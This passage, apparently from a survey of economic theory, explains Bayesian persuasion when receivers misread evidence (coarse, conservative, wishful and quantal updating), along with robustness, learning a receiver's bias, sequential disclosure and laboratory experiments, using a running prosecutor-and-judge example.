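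Suppose the judge rounds her beliefs to the nearest quarter, with ties rounded up. Her distortion function is then a step function, and a correct posterior of 0.375 becomes a belief of 0.5, which is enough for her to convict. Out of every 100 defendants, the prosecutor can therefore flag 50 innocent ones along with the 30 guilty ones, and he wins 0.3 ÷ 0.375 = 80 percent of cases. The judge's verdicts are right in 50 cases out of 100, compared with 70 if she had heard nothing.

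In Jakobsen's model, the prior must be the representative of its own cell, because a receiver who has seen no evidence keeps the belief she started with. Strict rounding breaks this requirement, since it moves the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0.25 after an empty report. If the cell around the prior, from 0.125 to 0.375, has 0.3 as its representative, the prosecutor still wins 80 percent of cases.

Finer rounding does not steadily reduce his advantage:

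| Judge rounds to the nearest | Correct posterior at which she convicts | Convictions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.50 | 60 |
| Quarter | 0.375 | 80 |
| Tenth | 0.45 | 66.7 |
| Twentieth | 0.475 | 63.2 |

The judge who rounds to thirds happens to have a boundary at the belief where she should change her verdict, so rounding does not make her decisions worse. Jakobsen shows more generally that a person who uses finer cells responds more to information but does not always make better decisions.

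A receiver is coarse if and only if her updating rule meets three conditions. The first is de Clippel and Zhang's test, so the distorted concave closure applies directly. Second, if two messages lead her to the same belief, learning only that one of the two occurred also leads her to that belief. Third, if the correct posterior is a belief she is prepared to hold, she adopts exactly that belief. Jakobsen proves that any rule meeting all three has a unique set of cells and representatives. Bayes' rule meets them too, with every belief in its own cell. It also meets their converses, for example that two messages lead to the same belief only if their likelihoods have the same ratios. Under mild conditions, a coarse receiver who satisfies any one of the converses is Bayesian.

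Coarse updating makes different predictions from conservative updating. A conservative judge always moves too little, whereas the judge who rounds to quarters moves too little when the evidence warrants 0.36 and too far when it warrants 0.38. Jakobsen shows that a coarse receiver always under-reacts only if the representatives lie on the edges of their cells, which would be a coincidence. A small change in the evidence usually leaves a coarse receiver's belief unchanged, but the belief jumps if the change crosses a boundary between cells. An experimenter could therefore tell the two rules apart by presenting a series of similar messages.

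The same framework describes people who are Bayesian most of the time. One person might ignore evidence that should move her belief by less than some minimum. If the judge's minimum is 0.3, the prosecutor has to produce a correct posterior of 0.6, and he wins half of his cases. Another person might update correctly but refuse to hold very extreme beliefs.

Jakobsen does not explain where the cells come from, but limited memory is one possible source. Jakobsen describes earlier work by Wilson on a person who must choose between two actions and can remember only a fixed number of mental states. Her best strategy is to give each mental state a set of beliefs and a representative.

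Jakobsen also suggests that persuaders may try to change the cells. For example, jurors who have seen the same evidence may argue about how much doubt is reasonable. Suppose a judge considers only three beliefs: certain innocence, her prior of 0.3 and certain guilt. If she switches to guilt when the correct posterior reaches 0.75, the prosecutor can win 40 cases per 100. If he first persuades her to lower that threshold to 0.6, he can win 50.

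### When recommendations are not enough

The revelation principle can fail for a receiver who distorts evidence, because her belief after a merged message need not be a weighted average of her beliefs after the separate messages.

Suppose that one of three suspects committed a crime, with prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The judge convicts the first suspect if she thinks he is more likely to be guilty than innocent, and otherwise acquits him. She infers too much from evidence, with α = 1 and β = 2. The suspect's lawyer commissions an investigation that always clears either the second or the third suspect. If one of them is guilty, it clears the other. If the first suspect is guilty, it clears one of them at random.

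A correct updater's belief in the first suspect's guilt stays at 0.6 after this investigation. Our judge squares the likelihoods. When the investigation clears the third suspect, she gives the first a weight of 0.6 × (½)² = 0.15 and the second a weight of 0.2 × 1² = 0.2. Her belief in the first suspect's guilt falls to 0.43, and she acquits. She also acquits when the investigation clears the second suspect, so the lawyer always wins.

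If the lawyer replaced the two reports with the single message "acquit", he would lose every time, because a message that always arrives carries no information and the judge's probability of guilt would stay at 0.6. If he can only recommend acquittal or conviction, his best policy is to recommend acquittal whenever his client is innocent and 82 percent of the time when the client is guilty. This wins 89 percent of cases, compared with the 80 percent he could win against a Bayesian judge. De Clippel and Zhang use the same updating rule in their own counterexample, which has three equally likely states.

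The lawyer's trick works because squaring the likelihoods penalises a state whose probability is divided between two messages. Halving the likelihood of a message when the first suspect is guilty cuts the weight on his guilt to a quarter. A judge with β = ½ would make the opposite mistake, and the same two reports would raise her belief in his guilt to 0.68. In *Inertial Updating*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) obtain a related result for a wider family of rules, in which one function distorts the prior and another distorts the likelihoods. The general form of the sender's best signal depends on whether the second function is concave or convex, which determines the states in which he reveals the truth. The first function does not change this form.

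De Clippel and Zhang also establish when recommendations are sufficient. With two states, it is enough that D rises with the correct posterior, as it does for the judges in the tables. With three or more states, recommendations suffice if D always maps a belief between two others to a point on the line segment joining their images. If D maps three beliefs on one line to three that are not, recommendations fail in some persuasion problem. Among one-to-one distortion functions, exactly the projective transformations preserve recommendations. These apply a linear map to the belief and then rescale the result to sum to 1. They include conservative updating, a different prior and Grether's rule with β = 1. Grether's rule with any other β fails.

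A coarse receiver can fail too. If two messages lead her to the same belief, Jakobsen's second condition ensures that merging them changes nothing. But two messages may lead her to different beliefs and the same action. With three or more states, the merged message may then fall into a third cell, whose representative leads her to a different action.

### Whether a sender prefers a receiver who errs

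A receiver's mistakes can hurt the sender. The conservative judge, for example, gives the prosecutor fewer convictions than a Bayesian judge does. De Clippel and Zhang ask whether any ranking of updating rules holds for all senders. A sender *unambiguously prefers* one receiver to another if, for every set of actions and every pair of payoffs, he can do at least as well with the first as with the second.

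Every sender weakly prefers a receiver who neglects correlation, or one who averages several reports, to a Bayesian receiver, because he can always send her a single report, which she reads correctly. If the sender cares only about the receiver's action, he also prefers a less conservative receiver to a more conservative one, because he can produce a wider range of beliefs.

This last ranking no longer holds when the sender's payoff also depends on the state. In de Clippel and Zhang's example, a manager can assign a new venture to Abe, assign it to Bob or drop it. The venture is equally likely to be good or bad. Abe gathers the information, and if the manager picks him, he gets 1 when the venture is good and −2 when it is bad. Otherwise he gets 0. The manager shares his interests when she picks him, but Bob would magnify both gains and losses, so she prefers Bob when she is more than 80 percent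 sure that the venture is good.

Abe wants the manager to be well informed but not so confident that she turns to Bob. If she is Bayesian, his best signal leaves her at 0 with probability 3/8 and at exactly 4/5 with probability 5/8. His expected payoff is

5/8 × (4/5 × 1 − 1/5 × 2) = 1/4.

Now let her be conservative with χ = 1/10. Her belief is 0.05 + 0.9μ, so she stays at 4/5 when the correct posterior is 5/6. Abe can give her more accurate information without losing the job. He sends the favourable message with probability 3/5, and his expected payoff is

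3/5 × (5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 2) = 3/10.

The manager's caution protects Abe from being replaced, and he takes fewer bad ventures. If he cared only about getting the job, her conservatism would hurt him, because he could get it 75 percent of the time with the Bayesian manager but only 73 percent with her.

De Clippel and Zhang prove that if two different updating rules both have one-to-one distortion functions, some sender does strictly better when the receiver uses the first rule and another does strictly better when the receiver uses the second. In particular, no such rule is better than Bayes' rule for every sender, or worse for every sender.

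The proof uses the fact that two such rules can lead to the same belief from different correct posteriors. A Bayesian judge holds a belief of 0.5 that the defendant is guilty when the evidence warrants 0.5, and the conservative judge with χ = 0.2 does so when it warrants 0.55. Suppose the judge orders a retrial only at a belief of exactly 0.5, and the sender gets nothing from any other decision. If the sender gains 1 from retrying a guilty defendant and loses 1.1 from retrying an innocent one, he expects 0.055 from each retrial the conservative judge orders and −0.05 from each one the Bayesian judge orders, so he prefers the conservative judge. If he instead gains 1 from retrying an innocent defendant and loses 0.9 from retrying a guilty one, the same calculation shows that he prefers the Bayesian judge.

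The theorem does not apply to coarse updating, which is not one-to-one, but the judge who rounds to quarters cannot be ranked against a Bayesian judge either. The prosecutor prefers the coarse judge, who gives him 80 convictions instead of 60, but a sender who needs the receiver to hold a belief of exactly 0.4 can succeed only with a Bayesian.

### Wishful thinking

In the rules so far, the receiver's mistake does not depend on what she stands to gain or lose. Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, study a receiver who leans towards beliefs that promise her a good outcome. She weighs the pleasure of expecting a high payoff against a psychological cost of departing from the correct posterior. If μ is the correct posterior and η the belief she adopts, she chooses η to maximise

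expected payoff under η − (1/ρ) × Σ η(ω) ln(η(ω) ÷ μ(ω)).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and ρ measures how wishful she is. If she plans to take action a, which pays u(a, ω) in state ω, the best belief for her is proportional to μ(ω) × e^(ρu(a, ω)), so she inflates the states in which that action pays well. Substituting this belief back into her objective shows that she takes the action with the largest value of

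Σ μ(ω) × e^(ρu(a, ω)).

A wishful thinker's belief depends on the correct posterior, so she has a distortion function, but the function changes with the payoffs. Our judge gets 1 for a just verdict of either kind, so wishful thinking favours neither verdict. She still convicts when the correct posterior reaches 0.5, and the prosecutor still wins 60 percent of cases. But with ρ = 2, she is 88 percent sure of guilt after g, because she likes to think that her verdict is right.

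The result is different when one action is riskier than the other. Suppose a person who skips a preventive treatment gets a payoff of 1 if she stays healthy and 0 if she falls ill, while the treatment gives her 0.7 for certain, after its cost. A Bayesian takes the treatment if her risk of illness is at least 0.3. A wishful person with ρ = 2 takes it only if the correct risk is at least 0.52. If the prior risk is 0.2, the best information campaign persuades a Bayesian 67 percent of the time and the wishful person 38 percent.

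The same bias benefits a seller of risky investments. Suppose an investment pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and a deposit pays 0.7 for certain. A Bayesian invests if the probability of success is at least 0.7, and the wishful investor invests if it is at least 0.48. If the prior probability of success is 0.3, a broker can sell to the Bayesian 43 percent of the time and to the wishful investor 63 percent of the time.

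Augias and Barreto prove that, when there are two actions, wishful thinking favours the one with the highest payoff and the widest range of payoffs. If one action has the highest payoff and the other the widest range, the favoured action depends on ρ. They use the result to explain why people in poor countries invest so little in preventive health care even when it is cheap, and why information campaigns do little to change this. The prediction fits this pattern, but distrust of the campaigns would also produce it.

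In the last application, a politician designs public information to win a majority vote on a proposal. Voters who come to support the proposal distort their beliefs in its favour, and those who oppose it distort theirs against it, although all have seen the same evidence. The politician does best by persuading the median voter. If partisan preferences are spread symmetrically around that voter, the information policy that wins the vote also makes the electorate's beliefs as polarized as possible.

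## Unknown mistakes and information released in steps, from 2022

To win 54.5 percent of cases against a conservative judge, the prosecutor has to know that her χ is exactly 0.2. If it is slightly higher, his evidence leaves her belief just below 0.5 and he wins no cases. He also sends only one message, although a real prosecutor could come back with more. Later work drops each of these assumptions. Not knowing the judge's mistake usually hurts the prosecutor, and being able to send more messages usually helps him.

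### Judges the prosecutor cannot identify

If the prosecutor can assign probabilities to the judge's possible updating rules, the method for a known rule needs only a small change. De Clippel and Zhang compute the prosecutor's payoff at each correct posterior under each rule, average these payoffs using his probabilities, and take the concave closure of the average.

Suppose the judge is either Bayesian or a conservative with χ = 0.5, who convicts only when the correct posterior reaches 0.7. Evidence designed to raise the posterior to 0.5 leads to 60 convictions per 100 cases with the Bayesian judge and none with the conservative one. Evidence designed to raise it to 0.7 leads to 42.9 with either judge. The prosecutor should therefore use the weaker evidence only if he is more than 5/7 sure that the judge is Bayesian.

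A prosecutor without such probabilities can plan for the worst case. De Clippel and Zhang let him assume only that the judge's belief lies within a distance ε of the correct posterior. He assigns each correct posterior the lowest payoff that any belief within that distance would give him, then takes the concave closure of the result. With ε = 0.1, a correct posterior of 0.55 is too low, because the judge's belief might be 0.45 and she would acquit. He has to aim for 0.6, so he flags 20 of the 70 innocent defendants instead of 30 and wins 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 50 percent of cases. He gets those 50 convictions whatever errors of that size she makes, but if she makes none, he could have won ten more.

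The judge may also learn something from another source. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) report in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* that Dworczak and Pavan (2022) found the best signal for a sender who does not know what else the receiver may learn. Suppose the judge reads all evidence correctly, but a witness unknown to the prosecutor may come forward. If the prosecutor's message leaves her at a belief t of at least 0.5, the most damaging witness either makes her certain of guilt or leaves her just below 0.5, and she convicts with a probability of only 2t − 1. The message arrives in a share 0.3 ÷ t of cases, so the prosecutor can count on convictions in a share 0.6 − 0.3 ÷ t of all cases. This share is largest at t = 1, so the most he can guarantee is 30 convictions in 100 cases, which he gets from an investigation that reveals the truth.

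### Receivers who choose nearly the best action

*Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) lets the receiver take any action whose expected payoff is within γ of the best, instead of distorting her belief. This covers small errors in belief, because a receiver whose belief is off by at most ε never loses more than 2ε in expected payoff. At belief μ our judge prefers conviction by 2μ − 1. With γ = 0.2 she is sure to convict only above 0.6, so the prosecutor again gets about 50 convictions. If she favored him within that margin, she might convict at 0.4, and he would get 75. With γ = 0.02 he gets between 58.8 and 61.2.

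Chen and Lin prove that a small γ changes the sender's best payoff only slightly in either direction, provided that each of the receiver's actions is the unique best one in some state. Both verdicts meet this condition. They show that the condition matters with an example that has two equally likely states. Action A always gives the receiver 0, while action B gives her 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The sender gets 1 if she takes A in the first state and 0 otherwise. A standard receiver who learns the state breaks ties in the sender's favour, so his expected payoff is ½. But B is never worse for her than A, so a receiver with any tolerance may always take B, and no signal guarantees the sender more than 0.

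Gradwohl and colleagues find similar failures when the sender knows the receiver's payoffs only to within a small interval. In their example, a job candidate, equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, chooses her referees. The recruiter can reject her, offer a short contract worth 0.1 to her, or offer a long one worth 1. If she is qualified, he hardly cares which contract he gives her. If the long one is exactly as good for him, she can choose referees who reveal the truth and get it half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If it is even slightly worse for him, he never offers it, and her expected payoff is at most 0.067.

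A candidate who plans for the worst aims at the short contract and expects 0.067, but she gives up about 0.43 if the recruiter would have offered the long one. She could instead minimise her *regret*, the largest shortfall from what she would have got if she had known his payoffs. With referees who reveal the truth, her shortfall is never much more than 0.017, so they are far better for her by this standard.

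The standard prediction still roughly holds in the judge's case. If the prosecutor knows each of her payoffs to within 0.05, he never needs to aim above 0.55, and he still wins 54.5 cases. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, a sender who plans for the worst stays close to the standard payoff exactly when one who minimises regret does. Both do so exactly when the standard payoff does not depend on how the receiver breaks ties. Almost all such problems meet this condition, but the candidate's does not.

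### Receivers who choose at random

Under *quantal response*, a receiver is more likely to take better actions, but doesn't always take the best one. Our judge would convict at belief μ with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β(1 − 2μ))), where β measures how reliably she picks the better verdict. At 0.5 she convicts half the time whatever β is, so the standard investigation wins about 30 cases instead of 60. The prosecutor's best investigation aims for a belief of about 0.62 and wins 44 cases if β is 10, but aims for about 0.52 and wins 57 if β is 100, so a more reliable judge gets less accurate evidence.

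Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, study a sender who does not know β and faces a receiver with two actions. If the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, he can use the signal that would be best against a fully rational receiver and still get at least half of what he could get if he knew β. The prosecutor example shows that the guarantee for this signal cannot be higher. As β grows, the prosecutor could win nearly 60 cases by raising the judge's belief in guilt to slightly above 0.5, but with the standard investigation he still wins only 30.

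The guarantee requires the sender to reveal each unfavourable state separately instead of merging them into one message against the action. Below even odds, the receiver's probability of acting rises at an increasing rate as her belief rises, so several messages, some more discouraging than others, lead her to act by mistake more often than one message that averages them. If the sender's payoff also depends on the state, no signal guarantees him any fixed share of what he could have got, even with two states.

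Merging messages can also hurt the sender when the receiver may take any nearly best action, because he has to allow for every action she might take after a message. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, give a problem with two actions and three states in which a sender who only recommends actions gets at most half of what he could guarantee without that restriction. With many actions, there are too many possible sets of responses to list. Yang and Zhang give algorithms that find the best signal quickly when there are few states or few actions, and prove that no fast exact algorithm works in general unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

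### When fear of mistakes makes a sender say less

The prosecutor gives a judge better evidence if he fears she will misread it, but other senders respond by revealing less. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion* (Massicot and Langbort, 2024) studies a receiver who estimates a number or a list of numbers, and whose estimate may be any value close to the correct one.

Suppose the state x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sender wants the receiver's estimate to be 0.75x, and he loses the square of the gap. If she is Bayesian, he reveals x, because that leaves a gap of 0.25x, while silence would leave a gap of 0.75x. Suppose instead that her estimate may be off by up to 0.5 and he minimizes his worst-case loss. If he reveals x, her error can add to the gap, and he loses (0.25|x| + 0.5)². If he stays silent at both x and −x, her correct estimate is 0, and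 his worst-case loss averages (0.75x)² + 0.25 over the two states. Silence is better when x is within 0.5 of zero, so he reveals only states farther from zero, which occur 62 percent of the time.

With several numbers to estimate, the exact solution is hard to find. Massicot and Langbort show that simple signals, which reveal some combinations of the numbers and hide the rest, come close to it. They also find that the sender shares less as the receiver departs further from Bayes' rule, and that this hurts her.

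### Learning a judge's bias from her verdicts

A prosecutor who faces the same judge in many cases can learn her bias instead of guarding against it. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* gives a method for doing this when the receiver is conservative and her χ is fixed but unknown. The sender sees only her actions, and the method's success is measured by his regret, which is how much less he earns over T rounds than he would have if he had known χ.

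Our judge convicts when the correct posterior reaches 0.3 + 0.2 ÷ (1 − χ), which is 0.55 when χ = 0.2. If the prosecutor aims too high, at 0.6, he still wins 50 cases per 100, only about 4.5 fewer than if he had aimed at exactly 0.55. If he aims slightly too low, at 0.54, he wins none. A shop that does not know what a customer will pay has the same problem, since a price slightly too high loses the whole sale.

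The method therefore approaches the cutoff from the safe side. The prosecutor keeps a range of possible values for 1 − χ, beginning at 0.286, the lowest value at which he can win at all, and ending at 1. He tests values upwards from the bottom of the range in equal steps, starting with a step of ½. When the judge refuses to convict, he keeps only the range between his last success and that failure. If he reaches the top without a refusal, he keeps the range above his last success. In either case he then squares the step and starts again. If the judge's true value is 0.8, his incriminating reports have these results:

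| Report | Value of 1 − χ tested | Correct posterior | Verdict | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.786 | 0.555 | Convicts | 0.786 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.848 | 0.536 | Acquits | 0.786 to 0.848 |
| 3 | 0.790 | 0.553 | Convicts | 0.790 to 0.848 |
| 4 | 0.794 | 0.552 | Convicts | 0.794 to 0.848 |
| 5 | 0.797 | 0.551 | Convicts | 0.797 to 0.848 |
| 6 | 0.801 | 0.550 | Acquits | 0.797 to 0.801 |

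After six reports and two lost convictions, the prosecutor can settle on a safe investigation that wins at most 0.1 fewer cases per 100 than the best possible one.

The prosecutor loses only a limited amount in each round of steps. If the range has length L, the step is about L², so he makes at most about 1/L safe tests, each losing an amount proportional to L, and then suffers at most one refusal. The steps shrink so fast (½, ¼, 1/16, 1/256) that a million cases need only six rounds. Halving the range each time would take about 20 tests, any of which could lose a conviction. Over T cases, total regret grows in proportion to log log T under the careful method and log T under halving, and no method's regret can grow more slowly than log log T.

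The same growth rate holds for any finite number of states and actions, after a preliminary search narrows the range. This result assumes that the receiver has a single best action at her prior and never picks an action that is only ever tied for best. If the receiver's prior is also unknown, persuading the judge is no harder, because the prosecutor needs to know only her cutoff. In general, though, regret with an unknown prior must grow at least as fast as log T, and whether any method achieves this rate is an open question.

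The judge in this model does not try to mislead the prosecutor, though she has a reason to. If her prior is 0.3, she gets 82.5 verdicts in 100 right when the prosecutor designs his evidence for a prior of 0.2, but only 70 when he knows her true prior. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, study a sender who has to learn the prior of a receiver who can act strategically on such an incentive but otherwise updates correctly. In one of their examples, a company charges for access to a language model and wants its customers to keep paying for attempts that may fail.

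To pass for a judge with a prior of 0.2, our judge would have to acquit even when the evidence raised her own belief in the defendant's guilt to 0.63, so she would accept some verdicts that she thinks are probably wrong. In Li and Lin's scheme, the sender delays her reward for doing this by recording her action but not using it to change his signal until a fixed number of rounds have passed. She cares less about the future than the present, so a long enough delay makes large deceptions unprofitable. Small deceptions may remain, but they have little effect on his estimate of her prior. He then takes the signal that would be best for the estimated prior and adds a margin of safety.

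The sender's regret grows at most in proportion to log² T, even when measured against a sender who knows the prior and can reward obedience now with better information later. The method does not address a receiver who both misreads evidence and hides how she misreads it.

### Coming back with more evidence

If the judge is Bayesian, the prosecutor has no reason to spread his evidence over time. Instead of showing her a series of tests, each chosen in light of earlier results, he could run them all in private and give her the complete record. By Bayes' rule, she would end with the same belief either way, so a single signal can reproduce any series.

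Azrieli and Das show that this fails for a conservative judge who treats the belief left by one message as her prior for the next. Let χ = 0.75. Conclusive proof of guilt takes her from 0.3 to

0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.475,

and she acquits. A second conclusive proof takes her to

0.75 × 0.475 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.606,

and she convicts. With one message the prosecutor wins no cases, but with two he convicts all 30 guilty defendants in every 100. He can do slightly better with two imperfect tests that each flag every guilty defendant. If the first flags one innocent defendant in six and the second flags 18 percent of those who remain under suspicion, the judge ends at 0.5 after two positive results, and he wins 32 cases.

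The prosecutor can also win a conviction by ordering another test after the first investigation clears the defendant. When the judge has χ = 0.2, his best single investigation convicts 54.5 of every 100 defendants. If a result clears the defendant, a Bayesian judge would be certain of innocence, but this judge still puts the probability of guilt at 0.06. The prosecutor, who knows the defendant is innocent, then orders a test that flags every guilty person and 4 percent of innocent ones. A positive result raises her estimate to 0.5, which is enough to convict. This convicts about 1.8 more of every 100 defendants, and he could keep testing the rest.

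In these examples the prosecutor needs the judge's belief to cross a cutoff. Releasing information in steps also helps a sender whose payoff rises in proportion to the receiver's belief, even though a single message to a conservative receiver could not raise his average payoff. Azrieli and Das consider two equally likely states and χ = 0.5. The sender reveals the state. If the news is bad, he stops, and the receiver's belief is 0.25. If it is good, he proves it again, which raises her belief from 0.75 to 0.875. Her belief now averages 0.5625 instead of 0.5. Repeating good news endlessly would raise the average to 0.625, and a slightly vaguer first message would raise it to 0.635.

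Azrieli and Das study problems like the prosecutor's, with two actions and a sender who cares only about which one the receiver takes. They prove that the sender always gains from releasing information in steps if three conditions hold. The receiver must never rule out a state completely. Repeated evidence of the same strength must eventually convince her. Her prior must always be a weighted average of the beliefs that a signal can give her, though the weights need not be the true probabilities. The third condition implies that the sender's best single signal sometimes leaves her unpersuaded, since otherwise she would have taken his preferred action at her prior. The other two imply that further evidence then has some chance of persuading her. If the third condition fails, the receiver may move towards the sender after every possible result, and one message can then be enough to persuade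 her every time.

A sender who shares the receiver's interests can also gain from releasing information in steps. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 1/2 chance that she needs surgery, and accepts it only if that probability reaches 2/3. One conclusive scan persuades her if χ, the weight she keeps on her prior belief, is at most 2/3. If χ is higher, her doctor has to show her at least one more.

However long the prosecutor keeps sending messages, he can win at most 72 of 100 cases. As with a receiver who averages reports, a conservative judge's belief in the guilt of an innocent defendant averages at most 0.3, so it can reach 0.5 in at most 60 percent of such cases. The prosecutor can therefore win at most 42 of the 70 cases with innocent defendants, in addition to the 30 with guilty ones. Nobody has a general method for finding his best series of messages. Their order matters, so the correct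 posterior no longer determines the judge's belief, and the prosecutor cannot find the best series by taking a concave closure.

### When timing makes no difference

*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* shows that the timing of information never matters to any sender if and only if the receiver's updating rule is divisible. The judge who infers too much (α = 1 and β = 2) has such a rule, so two reports move her belief exactly as far as one report that combines them.

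The converse also holds under some conditions, mainly that conclusive evidence takes the receiver to a belief that does not depend on her prior. If her rule is not divisible, some sender strictly prefers one message to two, or two to one. The proof uses receivers who are paid to report their beliefs accurately, because a sender can then have any preferences over those beliefs. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) contains a similar characterisation under different assumptions.

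Under Grether's rule the prosecutor gains from a second step exactly when α is below 1, whatever β is. A judge with α = ½ and β = 1 weakens her prior every time she updates, even if the report is blank. Blank reports therefore bring her closer to even odds before the real investigation begins:

| Blank reports sent first | Her belief when the investigation begins | Convictions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
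| 0 | 0.30 | 75.8 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 86.6 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 93.0 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 99.1 |

A judge would probably not drift towards conviction while reading empty pages. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* suggests limiting the number of steps or choosing another rule where such outcomes seem unnatural.

Conservative updating does not meet the condition about conclusive evidence, because a conservative judge's belief after a proof of guilt still depends on her prior. A second theorem replaces that condition with the requirement that uninformative reports leave beliefs unchanged, and it covers senders who care only about the receiver's action. It shows that at least one such sender gains by releasing information to a conservative receiver in steps.

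These gains depend on how the judge carries her belief from one message to the next. If she updated correctly throughout and distorted only her final belief, a series of messages would gain the prosecutor no more than a single message. If she went back to her original prior of 0.3 each time she discounted the evidence, a judge with χ = 0.75 would stay at a belief of 0.475 however many proofs of guilt she saw after the first. Azrieli and Das assume that her latest belief sums up everything she has seen, but they cite an experiment by Sarnoff (2025) in which this did not hold for a large fraction of subjects.

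## Laboratory experiments on persuasion and misread evidence

The theory predicts which signal a sender will choose and at what belief a receiver will change her mind, but these predictions are hard to test on real prosecutors and lobbyists. Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, points out that an outside observer does not know each side's private information and goals, or what other evidence the persuader could have produced. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes the evidence from outside the laboratory as sparse. Most tests are therefore games in which an experimenter sets the prior, the payoffs and the available signals, and pays participants according to the result.

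### Whether senders find the best signal

Nguyen turned Kamenica and Gentzkow's example into a card game. The sender has two red cards and three blue ones, and seals each card in a red or a blue envelope. A computer then draws one of the five envelopes. The receiver knows how the sender filled them and guesses the colour of the card inside. The receiver earns money if the guess is right, and the sender earns money if the guess is red.

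If the sender puts both red cards and one blue card in red envelopes, a receiver who sees a red envelope gives red a probability of 2/3. She therefore guesses red, and he wins 60 percent of the time. If he adds a second blue card, the probability falls to 1/2. He would then win 80 percent of the time if she always guessed red on seeing a red envelope, but less than 60 percent if she did so less than three-quarters of the time. Nguyen therefore treats the first plan as optimal.

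In the pilot sessions, senders chose more or less at random among six strategies over 16 paid rounds. For the main sessions, with 84 subjects, Nguyen cut the list to four strategies, extended play to 80 rounds and showed subjects the average payoff each strategy had earned. By the last round, about 70 percent of senders chose the best one. People can evidently learn the predicted strategy from a record of payoffs, but the pilot suggests that few work it out for themselves.

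Two other experiments support the basic model. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) found that a single sender used a noisy signal and that the receiver followed it, as the theory predicts. When a second sender could publicly add evidence, receivers learned and earned more, though the two senders together did not reveal everything. Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov (2019) compared persuading receivers with paying them. According to the 2019 version of *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, senders in this experiment kept more for themselves by using information than by using money, and on average played close to the prediction.

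*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022, and supplement) gave senders much more freedom. Its main experiment had 384 students at New York University. The computer drew one ball from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The sender moved sliders to set how often each message followed each colour. The receiver saw these settings and the message, then guessed the colour. The receiver earned $2 for a correct guess, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. The sender's best signal was to report "red" always when the ball was red and half the time when it was blue, which should lead the receiver to guess red two thirds of the time. Subjects played 25 rounds, with a new partner each time.

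The sender's credibility, in Lipnowski and colleagues' sense, was 0.2, 0.8 or 1. With the remaining probability, he saw the ball and could secretly change his message. In half of the treatments he could report any colour, and in the other half he could send a blank message but not name the wrong colour. Fréchette and colleagues measured how much he revealed as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a Bayesian receiver would make. This correlation is 0 if his messages reveal nothing useful and 1 if they reveal the colour.

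| Credibility | Free to misreport: predicted | Free to misreport: observed | Can only withhold: predicted | Can only withhold: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The changes go in the predicted directions. Senders who can lie become more informative with commitment, because receivers have no reason to believe them without it. Senders who cannot lie become less informative, because they can now commit to withholding some good news, so a blank message no longer reveals that the ball is blue. In theory the two columns should be equal under full commitment, but senders who could not lie revealed far more.

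Fréchette and colleagues trace most of this gap to what they call commitment blindness. When senders could misreport and had a credibility of 0.8, 46 percent of the observed strategies were close to the prediction. In another 30 percent, the sender set his sliders to report "red" whatever the ball's color, as he would if he had no commitment. These messages carried no information, and receivers mostly guessed blue. When senders could not lie, a third of the strategies showed the same mistake, but it led those senders to reveal nearly everything. A dislike of lying would not explain this pattern, since it would have made the senders who could lie more informative than predicted. The experiment cannot show whether these senders misunderstood commitment or misjudged their receivers.

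### The belief at which receivers switch

Nguyen's receivers did what the theory predicted in 91 percent of rounds, and Lu (2017) likewise reports in *Discussion of "Bayesian Persuasion"* that over 90 percent of guesses were optimal. But this test is easy to pass, because no arrangement of two red cards and three blue ones can produce a posterior between 1/2 and 2/3. The game therefore cannot distinguish a receiver who switches at 0.5 from one who switches at 0.65. A conservative receiver with χ as high as 0.6 would never make a guess that counted as wrong.

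The sliders in Fréchette and colleagues' game can produce any posterior. In a simpler version with full commitment, two messages and 70 subjects, receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when the correct posterior was above 1/2 and 11 percent of the time when it was below. Fréchette and colleagues then looked for the posterior cutoff that best explained each receiver's guesses. For 46 percent of receivers, one cutoff explained every guess, and for 89 percent it explained more than four guesses in five. The cutoffs varied widely, and only a quarter were within five percentage points of the one the same method would assign to a Bayesian. Some receivers were sceptical and needed more evidence than they should have, while others were gullible and needed less.

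De Clippel and Zhang's method requires a receiver with two actions to have a fixed cutoff, and a distortion function that rises with the correct posterior produces one. Many different distortions produce the same cutoff, though. With a prior of 1/3, a receiver who switches actions at a correct posterior of 2/3 may be conservative with χ = 0.5 or follow Grether's rule with α = 1 and β = ½.

The receiver may also read the evidence perfectly and resent the sender. At a posterior of 0.6, guessing blue costs her 40 cents on average and denies him $2, so she could punish him at little expense for a signal that leaves her almost nothing. Au and Li (2018) added reciprocity, the wish to reward kind treatment and punish unkind treatment, to the theory and tested it. In their experiment, senders chose posteriors directly, so receivers did not have to update. The 2019 version of *Rules and Commitment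 in Communication* reports that behaviour still departed from the standard theory, so errors in applying Bayes' rule cannot be the whole explanation.

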